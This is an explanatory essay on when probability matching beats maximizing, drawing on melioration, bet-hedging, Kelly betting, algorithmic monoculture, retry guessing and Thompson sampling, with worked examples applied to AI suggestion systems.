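Herrnstein and Vaughan proposed a process called melioration to explain how animals come to follow the matching law. An animal compares how much reward each option has recently given per visit and shifts towards the one that gives more. It stops shifting when the options give equal reward per visit, or when it has abandoned one of them. In both cases, its choices satisfy the matching law.

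Melioration leads to the best random mix with the two refilling levers, but in Prelec's example it lowers total reward. A person who takes the refilling option on 10% of trials gets about 0.17 rewards per choice from it and 0.03 from the steady option. Because the refilling option yields more, they choose it more often, which lowers its yield. They keep shifting until it also yields 0.03, by which time their total has fallen from 4.4 rewards per 100 trials to 3.0.

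Sakai and Fukai prove a general version of this result for learning systems. If a system adjusts its choice probabilities to raise its average reward but ignores how its past choices affect the payoffs, it settles where the matching law holds. Actor-critic learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, works this way.

In their example, option 1 yields 1 if the previous choice was option 2 and nothing if it was option 1. Option 2 yields 0.2 after option 1 and 0.4 after option 2. A system that chooses at random and follows the matching law takes option 1 on 75% of trials and earns an average of 0.25 per trial. The best random policy takes option 1 on 25% of trials and earns 0.45, while alternating between the options earns 0.6. Even always choosing option 2 earns 0.4, which is more than the system earns by matching.

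A record of past choices can fix the problem. Sakai and Fukai simulated a harder task in which the payoff depended on the current choice and the previous two. An actor-critic system that could use its last two choices reached the highest possible average payoff. Systems with the same learning method that could use only the last choice, or no past choices, had lower average payoffs.

Matching also has a practical defence when a decision-maker has had little time to learn. *Matching provides efficient decisions* (2024) simulated interval schedules with up to ten options. After evaluating the options once, a matching strategy collected 86.7% of the possible gain, compared with 54.1% for a greedy strategy. A maximizing strategy needed 29 evaluations on average to do as well as matching. But interval schedules already favour spreading choices across options.

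Current language models often fail to act on the delayed effects of their own choices. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had 16 models buy stock for a simulated produce wholesaler over 90 days. In some versions, customers who received short deliveries ordered less in later weeks. Only three models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule.

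The researchers looked more closely at 323 runs by nine of the models in which customers reacted this way. In 69 of them, the model linked falling orders to its own short deliveries in writing, but it protected all its customers within three days in only 12 of those. The study doesn't test for melioration, but the pattern resembles it, because covering a shortage costs money immediately, while the cost of losing a customer comes weeks later. The other 57 runs also suggest that a record of past choices may not be enough, since the model identified the problem and still did not act in time.

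### Repeated suggestions to one user

Prelec compares his example to eating lunch at the same restaurant every day. The menu has an ordinary dish that is just as appealing every day and an exotic one that is best enjoyed rarely. An AI system that suggests a drink to the same user every day may face a similar choice.

The refill formula gives a rough estimate of the best mix. Suppose a fresh coffee suggestion is worth 0.7 to the user and a fresh tea suggestion is worth 0.3. A used suggestion is worth nothing until it becomes fresh again, which happens with probability λ each day.

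| Daily chance of becoming fresh again | Best share of coffee |
|---|---|
| 80% | 100% |
| 50% | 81% |
| 30% | 69% |
| 10% | 63% |

The best share is close to 70% only when λ is about 0.3, so matching the user's preferences would be right only by coincidence. The matching law fails here too, because coffee is still worth more per suggestion than tea at each of the best mixes. Applying the formula to an AI system's suggestions is an inference, and real users may tire of suggestions in other ways. If the system can see its suggestions from earlier days, it should do better by choosing when to offer tea than by offering it at random.

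Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling the Accuracy-Diversity Trade-off in Recommendations*, reach a related conclusion about a single list of recommendations. They use the example of someone who is in the mood for comedy 80% of the time and action 20% of the time, and who will watch only one film. A second good comedy adds less than the first, so the list should maximize the chance of including at least one film the person likes. If each film in the right genre appeals with probability q, a list of c comedies and a action films succeeds with probability

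1 − 0.8(1 − q)^c − 0.2(1 − q)^a

For a list of ten, the best choice is ten comedies when q is 10%, eight comedies and two action films when q is 20%, and six comedies and four action films when q is 50%. Only the second list matches the person's 80/20 preferences. Peng and colleagues prove that as the list grows, the best mix approaches an equal split between genres, however unequal the preferences are, provided q is the same for every film. If films in one genre are less likely to appeal even to someone in the mood for it, that genre should get more places on a long list.

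Diminishing returns give no reason to vary the answer between 100 people who each ask once, since none of them has heard "coffee" before.

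## Bet-hedging when every copy faces the same risk

Adding up payoffs can favour the wrong policy when the result of each round sets the stake for the next. For example, an annual plant might make two types of seed. Type A survives only in wet years, which occur with probability 0.7, and type B survives only in dry years. Each seed that survives leaves three seeds for the next year. All the plants get the same weather.

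A line of plants that makes only type A grows 2.1-fold a year on average (0.7 × 3). A line that makes 70% A and 30% B grows 2.1-fold in a wet year and shrinks to 0.9 of its size in a dry one, for a lower average of 1.74. But the all-A line dies out in the first dry year. Its chance of lasting ten years is 0.7¹⁰, or just under 3%. If it does last, each original seed has 59,049 descendants, and this rare outcome raises the average over all possible ten-year histories to about 1,670 descendants per seed.

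Growth over many years is the product of the yearly growth factors. About 70% of the years in a long run will be wet, so the mixed line typically grows by the geometric mean, 2.1^0.7 × 0.9^0.3 = 1.63-fold a year.

| Share of type A | Average yearly growth | Long-run yearly growth | Descendants per seed after 7 wet and 3 dry years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 58 |
| 70% | 1.74 | 1.63 | 131 |
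| 90% | 1.98 | 1.40 | 28 |
| 100% | 2.10 | 0 | 0 |

In biology, bet-hedging means accepting a lower average payoff in return for higher long-run growth under shared risk. Brennan and Lo (2011) use it in *The Origin of Behavior* to explain probability matching. In their model, each individual makes one choice in its life and takes option A with a probability inherited from its parent. They prove that the line with the best probability outgrows every other line exponentially fast. In the seed example, the 70% line would outnumber the 90% line by about 2,200 to one after 50 typical years. Each line has to mix A and B, because a line of only A plants or only B plants would die out in its first bad year.

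### Why the best mix matches the odds

Taking logarithms turns the product of yearly factors into a sum. If a share π of the seeds are type A, the long-run growth rate is

p log(3π) + (1 − p) log(3(1 − π)) = log 3 + p log π + (1 − p) log(1 − π)

To find the best mix, write π_A and π_B for the two shares and use a Lagrange multiplier, λ, for the condition that they add up to 1:

L = p log π_A + (1 − p) log π_B − λ(π_A + π_B − 1)

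Setting the derivatives to zero gives p/π_A = λ and (1 − p)/π_B = λ, so each share is proportional to the probability of its year. The shares and the probabilities each add up to 1, so λ = 1 and π_A = p. This is a maximum because the logarithm curves downwards. The number of survivors doesn't affect the answer because log 3 is a constant. With more than two kinds of year, and one type of seed suited to each, the same steps show that each type's share should equal the probability of its year.

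A line that uses some other share π loses

p log(p/π) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − π))

from its growth rate. This is the KL divergence between the true odds and the mix, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the 90% line it comes to 0.154, which means about 14% less growth each year.

John Kelly's betting rule of 1956 comes from the same calculation. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and bets pay even money. A gambler who puts 70% of their money on heads and 30% on tails multiplies it by 1.4 on heads and by 0.6 on tails, which is the same as betting 40% on heads and keeping the rest. The money grows by about 8.6% per toss in the long run. Staking everything on heads grows the money by 40% per toss on average but almost certainly ends in ruin. Unlike a seed, the gambler's money can be divided, so Kelly's rule needs no randomness.

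The economist Paul Samuelson objected that this rule suits only investors with logarithmic utility, for whom every doubling of wealth is worth the same. Someone who values every dollar equally should bet everything on heads each time, however likely ruin becomes. Brennan and Lo accept the point for investments but think the biological case is stronger, because natural selection favours the lines that grow fastest, whatever any individual prefers.

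### When the wrong choice is not fatal

The match between the mix and the odds is exact in this example because the wrong type leaves nothing. Suppose the right type leaves a survivors and the wrong type leaves b. The population then grows by b + π(a − b) in a wet year and a − π(a − b) in a dry one, and the best share of type A is

π = (p(a + b) − b) / (a − b)

The best share of type A reaches 100% once p is at least a/(a + b). With a = 3, b = 1 and p = 0.7, the best share is 90%, which gives 2.17-fold long-run growth, compared with 2.16-fold for all type A and 2.13-fold for the 70/30 mix. Some hedging is still worthwhile, but matching does worse than maximizing. If b rises above 3/7 of a, or about 1.29 survivors here, it is best to make only type A.

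Brennan and Lo prove a more general result that allows any payoffs for the two options in each kind of year. Matching is approximately right when A does far better than B in one kind of year and far worse in the other. It is exactly right only for special combinations of payoffs.

Dan Cohen's 1966 model of seed germination is a classic biological example. A desert seed can sprout now or stay dormant in the soil. Suppose a sprouting seed leaves Y seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, while a dormant seed survives either kind of year with probability s. Brennan and Lo's formula gives the best share of seeds to sprout as (pY − s)/(Y − s), where p is the probability of a good year. If p is 0.7 and s is 0.8, the best share is 59% when Y is 3 and 67% when Y is 10. It approaches 70% only when a good year yields so many seeds that the dormant ones hardly matter.

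Biologists call this kind of spreading diversified bet-hedging. In conservative bet-hedging, every individual takes the same safer option. Brennan and Lo compare an option that always produces three offspring with one that produces either two or four with equal probability. Both average three, but over two generations a population taking the safe option grows ninefold, while a population taking the gamble grows only eightfold if it has one good generation and one bad one.

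A safe option can also beat matching in the example of wet and dry years. If a third type of seed left 1.7 survivors in any weather, a line that made only this type would outgrow the 70/30 mix, at 1.70 against 1.63. The best mix, 31% type A and 69% the safe type, would do better still, at about 1.77. It contains no type B, although 30% of years are dry.

### Shared and independent risks

Everything so far depends on all the plants getting the same weather each year. If each seed landed in its own patch of ground, wet with probability 0.7 independently of the others, about 70% of the patches would be wet every year. A large all-A population would then grow 2.1-fold each year, with almost no chance of dying out, while the 70/30 mix would grow only 1.74-fold. Brennan and Lo prove that maximizing is always the best strategy when risks are fully independent.

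A population can also grow faster when its members face independent risks than when they share the same risk. When the odds are 60/40 and a wrong choice is fatal, Brennan and Lo calculate that the best population under independent risks grows 17.6% faster per generation than the best one under shared risks. After 50 generations, it is about 3,325 times as large.

Most real risks are partly shared. In the nesting example from *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, rain floods every nest in the valley, but some valleys have high ground. Suppose 80% of the seed patches are wet in a wet year and 20% in a dry one. A type A seed then leaves an average of 2.4 survivors in wet years and 0.6 in dry years. With these averages as a and b, the formula for partial losses raises the best share of type A from 70% to 83%. If only 70% of patches follow the year's weather, the best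 share is 100%. Independent risks therefore weaken the case for hedging, as smaller losses do, and can remove it entirely.

### Whether this explains human matching

In *To maximize or randomize?*, Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021) tested whether people randomize more when the evolutionary model favours it. Volunteers guessed 200 times which of two film stars' pictures would appear, and one picture appeared 70% of the time. Some earned two virtual dollars for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one, and the model predicts 70/30 matching for these payoffs. Others earned two for a right guess and one for a wrong guess. The threshold a/(a + b) is then 2/3, below 0.7, so the model predicts maximizing. Always guessing the more common picture would earn the most on average in both conditions.

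Among the 75 people in the analysis, those with all-or-nothing payoffs chose the common picture less often (z = 2.01, one-sided p = 0.022). Neither group's choices matched the predicted shares exactly. A wrong guess cost twice as much in the all-or-nothing condition, so if people were only responding to incentives, they should have chosen the common picture more often there.

But the evidence is thin. The difference appeared only among people who said they had used a strategy. People randomized more if they thought they had found a pattern or if they had taken a class in probability or statistics. This is hard to reconcile with the cups study, which linked reflection to maximizing. The game also had independent risks and additive earnings, so Lo and colleagues have to assume that people brought to it a habit that evolved under shared risks.

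Matching can also evolve without any shared disasters. In *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012) bred simulated animals with small neural networks for 1,000 generations. The animals predicted the next digit in a repeating string that was two-thirds ones, and scored a point for each right answer. When the string was short enough to learn, they evolved to predict it almost perfectly. The researchers then shuffled the digits, and these animals matched, getting about 56% right. Animals that had evolved with strings too long to learn always guessed the common digit and got about 67% right.

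Feher da Silva and Baldo conclude that matching is a by-product of looking for patterns. In their task, finding a pattern raises accuracy by a third compared with always guessing the common digit, whereas matching on a random sequence lowers it by only a ninth. The ability to find patterns can therefore improve accuracy overall even if it sometimes leads to matching on random sequences.

The two explanations also rely on different readings of the animal evidence. Brennan and Lo cite reports of matching in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates as a sign of its ancient origin. Feher da Silva and Baldo cite experiments in which rats, monkeys, pigeons and fish maximize, and the baboons that Saldana and colleagues trained also maximized. Brennan and Lo also treat probability matching and Herrnstein's matching law as the same thing, so some of their examples may come from animals visiting food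 sources that refill. Their proof establishes when selection would favour matching, but not that people match for this reason.

### One model with many users

When one AI model answers many people, a mistaken belief in the model can affect all of them at once, as a dry year affects all the seeds. Even models from different companies tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors are more correlated between more accurate models.

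*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that any claim of excessive agreement needs a baseline for how much agreement to expect. Different models can fail on the same questions just because those questions are hard for all of them. But copies of a single model share their errors by construction, so the comparison with the seeds is worth testing.

Suppose 1,000 people ask the same factual question, and the model has a credence of 0.7 in one answer and 0.3 in another. If it always gives the likelier answer, either all 1,000 people get the right answer or none do, for an average of 700. If it matches its credences, either about 700 or about 300 people get the right answer, for an average of 580. Matching prevents the case where everyone gets a wrong answer, but it gives 120 fewer right answers on average. Shared errors alone are therefore no reason to match if the harms from wrong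 answers simply add up.

A reason to mix appears if the first right answers are worth more to society than later ones. The best mix then depends on how quickly the value of extra right answers falls:

| Value of a share x of users getting the right answer | Best share for the likelier answer |
|---|---|
| Proportional to x | 100% |
| Proportional to the square root of x | 84% |
| Logarithm of x | 70% |

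A softmax policy that starts from the model's credences gives the same shares at a temperature of 0 (in the limit), 0.5 or 1. Only the logarithm gives exact matching, and it treats a case where nobody gets the right answer as infinitely bad. That penalty makes sense for a line of plants, which ends if no seeds survive, but it is much too strong for a wrong drink suggestion, which doesn't reduce the number of people who ask for a drink tomorrow.

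Bet-hedging gives even less support to matching people's known preferences. If the system always suggests coffee, it always satisfies the 70% of users who want it, so there is no shared risk to hedge. Suggesting coffee 70% of the time does maximize the product of all users' chances of getting a suitable suggestion. But multiplying those chances reflects a view about fairness between people, and nothing here grows or dies out.

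Losses can multiply when many people act on the same advice and live off the results. Suppose a model recommends a crop to every farmer in a valley, and each year's harvest supplies the next year's seed. If the wrong crop fails completely, the valley faces the same problem as the plants. But stores, insurance and trade with other valleys reduce the loss. With 70/30 odds, the reason for mixing crops disappears once a bad year leaves the farmers with more than 3/7 of what a good year does.

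Sometimes the main harm comes from all systems failing at once. Suppose two hospitals back each other up, so that a patient is harmed only if both systems miss a diagnosis. Two copies of a model that misses 10% of cases would miss the same 10%. Two models that each miss 15% independently would both miss only 2.25% of cases, although they would make more errors in total. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) finds a similar trade-off in training. With a fixed amount of data, two weaker models trained on separate halves often fail together less than two copies of one model trained on all of it. This supports making errors independent, but matching at random is an inefficient way to do that with a single model.

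### Employers that share an algorithm

Shared errors can also do harm through competition, even if payoffs are simply summed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that each hire one candidate, in random order. Each firm can rely on its own human evaluator or on a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire has to take the next candidate on the same ranking, errors included, whereas its own evaluator would give it an independent ranking.

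Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee that has hired the top person on its list and needs one more. Under common models of ranking errors, the committee does better by drawing up a new list the next day than by hiring the runner-up. They prove that an algorithm can be just accurate enough that each of two firms prefers it whatever the other does, even though together they would hire better people if both kept their human evaluators.

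*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that this loss is limited. It generalizes the model to any number of firms and sources of advice, and proves that when firms choose their advice selfishly, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best possible total. The guarantee requires each source to be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Both papers define social welfare as a sum, so their case for variety does not depend on losses multiplying.

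For an individual applicant, though, the chances of rejection do multiply, because being shut out means being rejected by every employer. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) traces the best-known form of this objection to Creel and Hellman, who warned in 2022 that a single algorithm could exclude the same people across a whole sector. Suppose three employers each interview 25 of 100 applicants. If all three use the same ranking, 75 people get no interview. If each employer holds an independent lottery with equal chances, each applicant has a 0.75³ chance of getting no interview, so about 42 people get none on average.

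An equal lottery ignores the applicants' merits. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) proposes lotteries weighted by the strength of each person's claim, such as merit or need. A full lottery sometimes passes over very strong candidates, so the paper also tests a partial one, which gives half the places to the strongest candidates and draws the rest from the next group. In a simulation where each employer selected a quarter of the applicants, the partial lottery reduced the expected share of suitable people selected by about 2 percentage points. With three or more employers, the number of people rejected by all of them fell by over 20%.

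Jain and colleagues also used Swiss records to simulate the allocation of help to people at risk of long-term unemployment. They trained 11 versions of a model on different samples of the data. People whom all 11 versions ranked in the top quarter got a place, and the others entered a lottery weighted by the number of versions that ranked them there. With one type of model, the weighted lottery filled 32% of the places and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. A lottery among people near the cut-off, with the same number of places, lowered it by 0.6 points. The weighted lottery resembles matching, but only for people whom some versions ranked in the top quarter and others did not.

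Hedden and Raghavan doubt that variety reduces exclusion when the number of jobs is fixed. If two firms hire one person each from three applicants, one applicant will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. When nothing is known about the rankings, each applicant's chance of being that person is one in three either way. In the interview example, lotteries help more people because a shared ranking gives 25 people three interviews each. Once each of those people has taken a job, the other firms have to look further down the list.

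They find the argument from information more convincing. Several algorithms of similar quality that make different errors can together pick better candidates than any one of them used everywhere. But a single system that combines their outputs could do at least as well, and often better, if it is practical to build.

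## Guessing an unknown goal over repeated attempts

A wrong guess matters less if the agent can try again. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a cookie in one of two jars. Someone who always looks in the left jar will never find a cookie in the right one, but someone who picks a jar at random each time will find it eventually. A more practical example in the paper is a doctor who is unsure which illness a patient has and prescribes a medicine, with the patient coming back each week until one works.

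An AI system faces the same problem if a user has one settled favourite drink and the system makes suggestions until the user accepts. Suppose its credence is 70% in coffee and 30% in tea, and it suggests coffee with the same probability π every time. If coffee is right, it needs 1/π attempts on average. If tea is right, it needs 1/(1 − π). Weighting these by the credences gives

expected attempts = 0.7/π + 0.3/(1 − π)

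With more options, this becomes the sum of p/π over all of them. To minimize the sum while the probabilities add up to 1, we add a Lagrange term λπ for each option and set each derivative to zero. This gives p/π² = λ, so each option's probability should be proportional to the square root of the credence in it. For the drinks, the square roots are 0.84 and 0.55, so coffee's probability should be 0.84/(0.84 + 0.55), or about 60%.

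| Policy | Attempts if coffee is right | Attempts if tea is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always coffee | 1 | never succeeds | infinite |
| 70/30 (matching) | 1.43 | 3.33 | 2 |
| About 60/40 (square root) | 1.65 | 2.53 | 1.92 |
| 50/50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Coffee first, then tea | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |

Matching takes as many attempts, on average, as ignoring the credences and guessing uniformly at random. When the guessing probabilities π equal the credences p, every term p/π equals 1, so the expected number of attempts is the number of options.

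Press derives the same rule for security screening in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*. Officers are looking for one person in a large population and pick people at random for extra checks. Suppose 10 people in 100 are each nine times as likely to be that person as any of the other 90. Picking people in proportion to their risk takes 100 checks on average, the same as ignoring risk, because the officers keep rechecking the same ten people. Under the square-root rule, as Scientific American's *Face Value* explains, someone nine times as likely to be guilty gets three times as many checks. This lowers the average to 80. Officers who could work down a list, starting with the ten high-risk people, would need about 30.

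Eysenbach and Levine connect the rule to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds an entropy bonus to the expected reward and produces a softmax policy. If the reward for each option is half the logarithm of its credence, softmax at temperature 1 gives the square-root rule. For the drinks, this is the same as keeping the reward gap of 0.85 and raising the temperature to 2.

### When matching is the best way to retry

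The square-root policy minimizes the average number of attempts, and other aims lead to other policies. In *Are Guessing, Source Coding, and Tasks Partitioning Birds of a Feather?*, Kumar, Sunny and colleagues (2020) prove a general result that covers this kind of guessing. If the cost of each possible goal is its expected wait, 1/π, raised to a power ρ, the best policy makes each π proportional to p^(1/(1+ρ)). In the drinks example, the best policy guesses coffee 57% of the time when ρ is 2, 60% when ρ is 1 and 64% when ρ is 0.5.

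As ρ approaches zero, the share approaches 70%. Matching is exactly optimal if the penalty is the logarithm of the expected wait, by the same derivation as for the seeds. On that scale, going from one expected attempt to two is as bad as going from ten to twenty. A user who finds each refused suggestion equally annoying would not score the system this way.

A limit on the number of attempts also changes the answer. If the system has k attempts, its chance of making at least one right suggestion is

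1 − 0.7(1 − π)^k − 0.3π^k

With one attempt, the system should always suggest coffee. With two, it should suggest coffee exactly 70% of the time, which succeeds 79% of the time, compared with 70% for always suggesting coffee. The best share of coffee suggestions falls to 60% with three attempts and 52% with ten. Matching is optimal for any two options when there are exactly two attempts. It isn't optimal for two attempts at three options with credences of 70%, 15% and 15%, where the best policy picks the most likely option 81% of the time.

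### What memory changes

These policies are best only for a system that can't remember what it has already tried. A system with memory can suggest coffee and then, if the user refuses, tea. This takes 1.3 attempts on average and never more than two. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024) gives the general rule that a guesser who keeps track of earlier guesses should try the options in order of decreasing probability, which requires no randomness.

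Eysenbach and Levine admit that their assumption is strong, but defend it as realistic where failing at one task provides no information about what the true task might be. But in their model only one goal is right, so each failure rules out the goal that was tried. That hardly matters when there are a million possible goals, but when there are only two, one failure identifies the right one. Similarly, the doctor in their example would not prescribe a medicine again after reading in the patient's notes that it had failed.

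Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, gives a similar argument for random policies in machine learning. An agent has to name the animal in a picture and can keep guessing until it is right. If its policy always gives the same label to the same picture, it will repeat a wrong guess forever, whereas even completely random guessing eventually succeeds. Here too, the problem arises because the policy depends only on the picture. An agent that could also see its earlier guesses could avoid repeating them.

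Memory helps less when a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the guess was wrong. Press considers the case where a check can miss the guilty person. Even officers with a perfect list then have to go back over it, so their advantage over random checks shrinks. Memory would likewise help the doctor less if a medicine cured only half the patients with the illness it treats.

A chatbot's earlier suggestions are usually visible in the conversation, so it can go through the options in order. If the user starts a new conversation after each refusal and the system keeps no record, the 60/40 policy is better than both matching and maximizing.

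Eysenbach and Levine also suggest that their result may help explain why probability matching is common in nature. This is doubtful because their best policy is closer to 50/50 than matching is, whereas people in the guessing experiments usually match or choose the likelier outcome even more often. Those experiments also draw a new outcome on every trial, so there is no fixed goal to find by trying again.

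### How Thompson sampling learns

An agent with a memory can rule out failed guesses, and it can also revise its credences when the feedback is uncertain. Thompson sampling, which dates from a 1933 proposal for clinical trials, revises credences this way while still choosing at random.

Suppose a system suggests drinks to a long series of users. In fact 70% of them accept coffee and 30% accept tea, but the system doesn't know these rates. It learns only whether each user accepts the drink it suggests. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, set out the method, which for the drinks works like this:

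1. For each drink, the system keeps a probability distribution over the acceptance rate. At first, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely.
2. It draws one plausible rate for each drink from these distributions.
3. It suggests the drink with the higher drawn rate.
4. It updates the distribution for that drink. After a acceptances and b refusals, this is a beta distribution with parameters a + 1 and b + 1, which becomes narrower as the numbers grow.

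The system suggests coffee with a probability equal to its current credence that coffee has the higher acceptance rate. This probability starts at 50%. If the first user accepts coffee, it rises to 67%. If the system then suggests coffee twice more, with one acceptance and one refusal, it falls to 60%. A refusal of tea next would raise it to 80%. After ten suggestions of each drink, with seven acceptances for coffee and three for tea, it is 96%. After 30 suggestions of each with the same acceptance rates, it is about 99.9%.

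The system therefore ends up suggesting coffee almost every time, although 30% of users still want tea. Thompson sampling suggests each drink with a probability equal to the system's credence that the drink is better on average, not the share of users who prefer it, and the credence for coffee approaches certainty.

Russo and colleagues warn against a mistake that would change this result: simulating the next user's response when the system should draw a plausible acceptance rate. Suppose the system knew both rates, simulated one response to each drink, and suggested the drink that got a simulated acceptance, tossing a coin if the responses were the same. It would suggest coffee 70% of the time (49% from simulations where only coffee was accepted, plus 21% from coin tosses). This would never change, because more data cannot make one user's response certain.

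### Why the randomness helps, and why it fades

The usual alternative is a greedy policy, which always picks the option with the highest estimated success rate. Russo and colleagues show how it can keep choosing an inferior option. In their example, three options succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and the policy starts with an estimate of 50% for each. If it tries the worst option first and succeeds twice, its estimate for that option rises while the other two stay at 50%, so it may never try them. In 10,000 simulations of 1,000 rounds, the greedy policy often settled on a poor option, while Thompson sampling was nearly always choosing the best one by the end.

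Another remedy is to pick an option uniformly at random in a small fraction of rounds. This wastes trials on options that have already proved bad. Suppose one option has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, another in 400 of 1,000, and a third in two of five. Uniform exploration tries the second and third equally often. Thompson sampling picks the first about 82% of the time, the third about 18%, and the second almost never, because only the third could still turn out to be better than the first.

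Researchers measure the reward lost while learning as regret, the gap between the expected rewards of the best option and the chosen one. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) and *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) study rewards of 0 or 1 with fixed success rates. In this setting, Thompson sampling's total expected regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In the long run, no method that works well for all possible success rates can do better.

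When regret grows logarithmically, going from 1,000 rounds to a million roughly doubles it. A system that matched the 70/30 preference shares forever would lose 0.12 acceptances per round, or 120 in the first 1,000 rounds and 120,000 in a million.

Exploring helps only if trying an option teaches the agent something it couldn't learn otherwise, which was not the case in the experiments with lights. An agent that gets no feedback never changes its credences, so Thompson sampling becomes permanent matching. This would also happen to a language model that varied its answers in proportion to its credences but kept no record between conversations. It would sometimes choose options it had lower credence in and learn nothing from them, unless its developers used the responses to retrain it.

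Some of the randomness can be wasteful even with feedback and memory. For the user with one settled favourite, a Thompson sampler suggests coffee first 70% of the time and tea 30%, then switches if it was wrong. It needs 1.42 attempts on average, compared with 1.3 for starting with coffee every time. Either first suggestion would reveal the favourite, so the system gains nothing by sometimes starting with tea.

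Thompson sampling can also miss the best way to learn. Russo and colleagues describe a problem with k ordinary actions, of which one pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. An extra action pays at most a half, but its payoff reveals which ordinary action pays 1. Thompson sampling never takes the extra action because that action is never the best one. With 100 ordinary actions, it needs about 50 attempts to find the right one, while an agent that starts with the extra action knows the answer from the second round on. Similarly, asking a user a clarifying question may score worse than any right answer, so a Thompson sampler would keep guessing instead of asking.

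The agent also has to stick with its random choice long enough to learn from it. In another example from the tutorial, a reward lies at one end of a corridor, and the agent starts in the middle. If the agent draws a belief about which end has the reward and walks all the way there, it learns the answer in one trip, but if it makes a new draw at every step, it wanders back and forth. When each end is ten steps away, the wandering agent has a one in 512 chance of reaching either end in ten steps.

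### Hypotheses as voters

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant offered a different justification for Thompson sampling in 2022. He treats each hypothesis about the world as a voter. Its favourite action is the one with the highest expected reward if the hypothesis is true, and its vote is weighted by the agent's credence in the hypothesis.

Garrabrant compares three ways to decide. An agent can average the expected rewards over all hypotheses and take the action with the highest average, which is maximizing. It can take the action with the most votes. Or it can look at the probability that its policy gives to each hypothesis's favourite action, and choose the policy that makes the weighted geometric mean of these probabilities as high as possible. For the drinks, this means maximizing

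π^0.7 × (1 − π)^0.3

Always suggesting coffee scores 0, because the term for the tea hypothesis is 0 and the score multiplies the two terms. The logarithm of this score has the same form as the seeds' growth rate, so matching is again the best policy.

Voting limits the influence of unlikely hypotheses that predict enormous rewards. A hypothesis with a credence of one in a million can dominate an average if it predicts a large enough reward, but it gets at most a millionth of the votes. Plurality voting also has this advantage, and it doesn't lead to matching. The geometric mean adds a kind of proportional representation, in which no hypothesis loses all its influence, though someone who cares only about reward could reasonably ask why hypotheses should be represented at all.

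Garrabrant answers that a false belief can survive because the agent never tests it. In his example, one hypothesis is almost entirely true but wrongly predicts that wolves will eat anyone who takes a certain action. Suppose the action is walking through a forest, which gives a reward of 1 a day, while the road around it gives 0.5. If being eaten has a reward of −100 and the agent's credence in the wolves is 1%, the forest has an expected reward of −0.01, so a maximizing agent takes the road every day. It never sees the wolf prediction fail, so its credence in the hypothesis never falls.

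Occasional random exploration doesn't fully solve this. If the agent explores at a constant rate, it never stops making needless mistakes. If it explores less and less, it may never test a belief that applies only on rare occasions. Suppose the hypothesis predicts wolves only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the agent explores with probability 1/t on day t. Even if exploring always means entering the forest, the agent has a 29% chance of never entering on a day when it expects wolves. With Thompson sampling, the chance of taking the right action approaches 1 if the agent starts with some credence in the true hypothesis.

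This is a good argument for testing beliefs when mistakes are survivable. But Thompson sampling depends only on which action is best under each hypothesis, not on how much worse the others are. An agent using it with a 1% credence in wolves enters the forest 99% of the time, whether wolves would lose it one point or a million. The long-run guarantee is of little use to an agent that may not survive testing its beliefs.

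Garrabrant also concedes that the argument from exploration fails when there is no time left to learn. An agent in that position should do what looks best. Russo and colleagues make a similar point about a gambler playing a slot machine with many levers while waiting for friends. If the friends will probably arrive before the gambler could try every lever, the gambler should stay with a good one rather than keep looking for the best.

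### The suitcase lock

One objection to Garrabrant's proposal involves a suitcase with a six-digit lock. On each turn, a player can guess the combination or pass. The payoff is 10 for a right guess, 1 for a wrong guess, and 9 for passing. With a million equally likely combinations, a guess has an expected payoff of 1.000009, so the player should pass. Guessing is better for the current turn only when the player is at least 8/9 sure of one combination.

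Thompson sampling never passes. It draws one combination and takes the action that would be best if that combination were the true one, which is to enter it and collect 10. Passing is not the best action under any of the million hypotheses, although it is close to the best under all of them.

The value of learning the combination could justify guessing only in a very long game. Each wrong guess scores 8 less than passing, and a player who remembers past guesses makes about 500,000 wrong ones on average. Knowing the combination then earns only 1 more per turn than passing. Searching until the lock opens therefore beats always passing only if the game lasts more than about 4.5 million turns. A version of the objection in which the player can test a combination without penalty while passing removes this motive entirely, but a player using Thompson sampling still guesses instead of passing.

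The fault comes from reducing each hypothesis to its best action before combining the hypotheses, which discards the information that passing is nearly as good. Plurality voting does this too, so the geometric mean is not the cause. If the player instead treats the combination as a random event within a single hypothesis, passing is the best action under that hypothesis. The decision therefore depends on which uncertainties the player counts as separate hypotheses. Garrabrant thinks the right way to separate them depends on the context and has no general rule for it.

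The hypotheses could instead bargain over rewards, choosing the policy with the highest geometric mean of its expected rewards under each hypothesis. Passing earns 9 under every hypothesis, so it would win. Garrabrant is wary of this method because the result depends on which outcome counts as zero, since adding a constant to every reward can change which policy has the highest geometric mean. Votes avoid this problem because probabilities have a natural zero.

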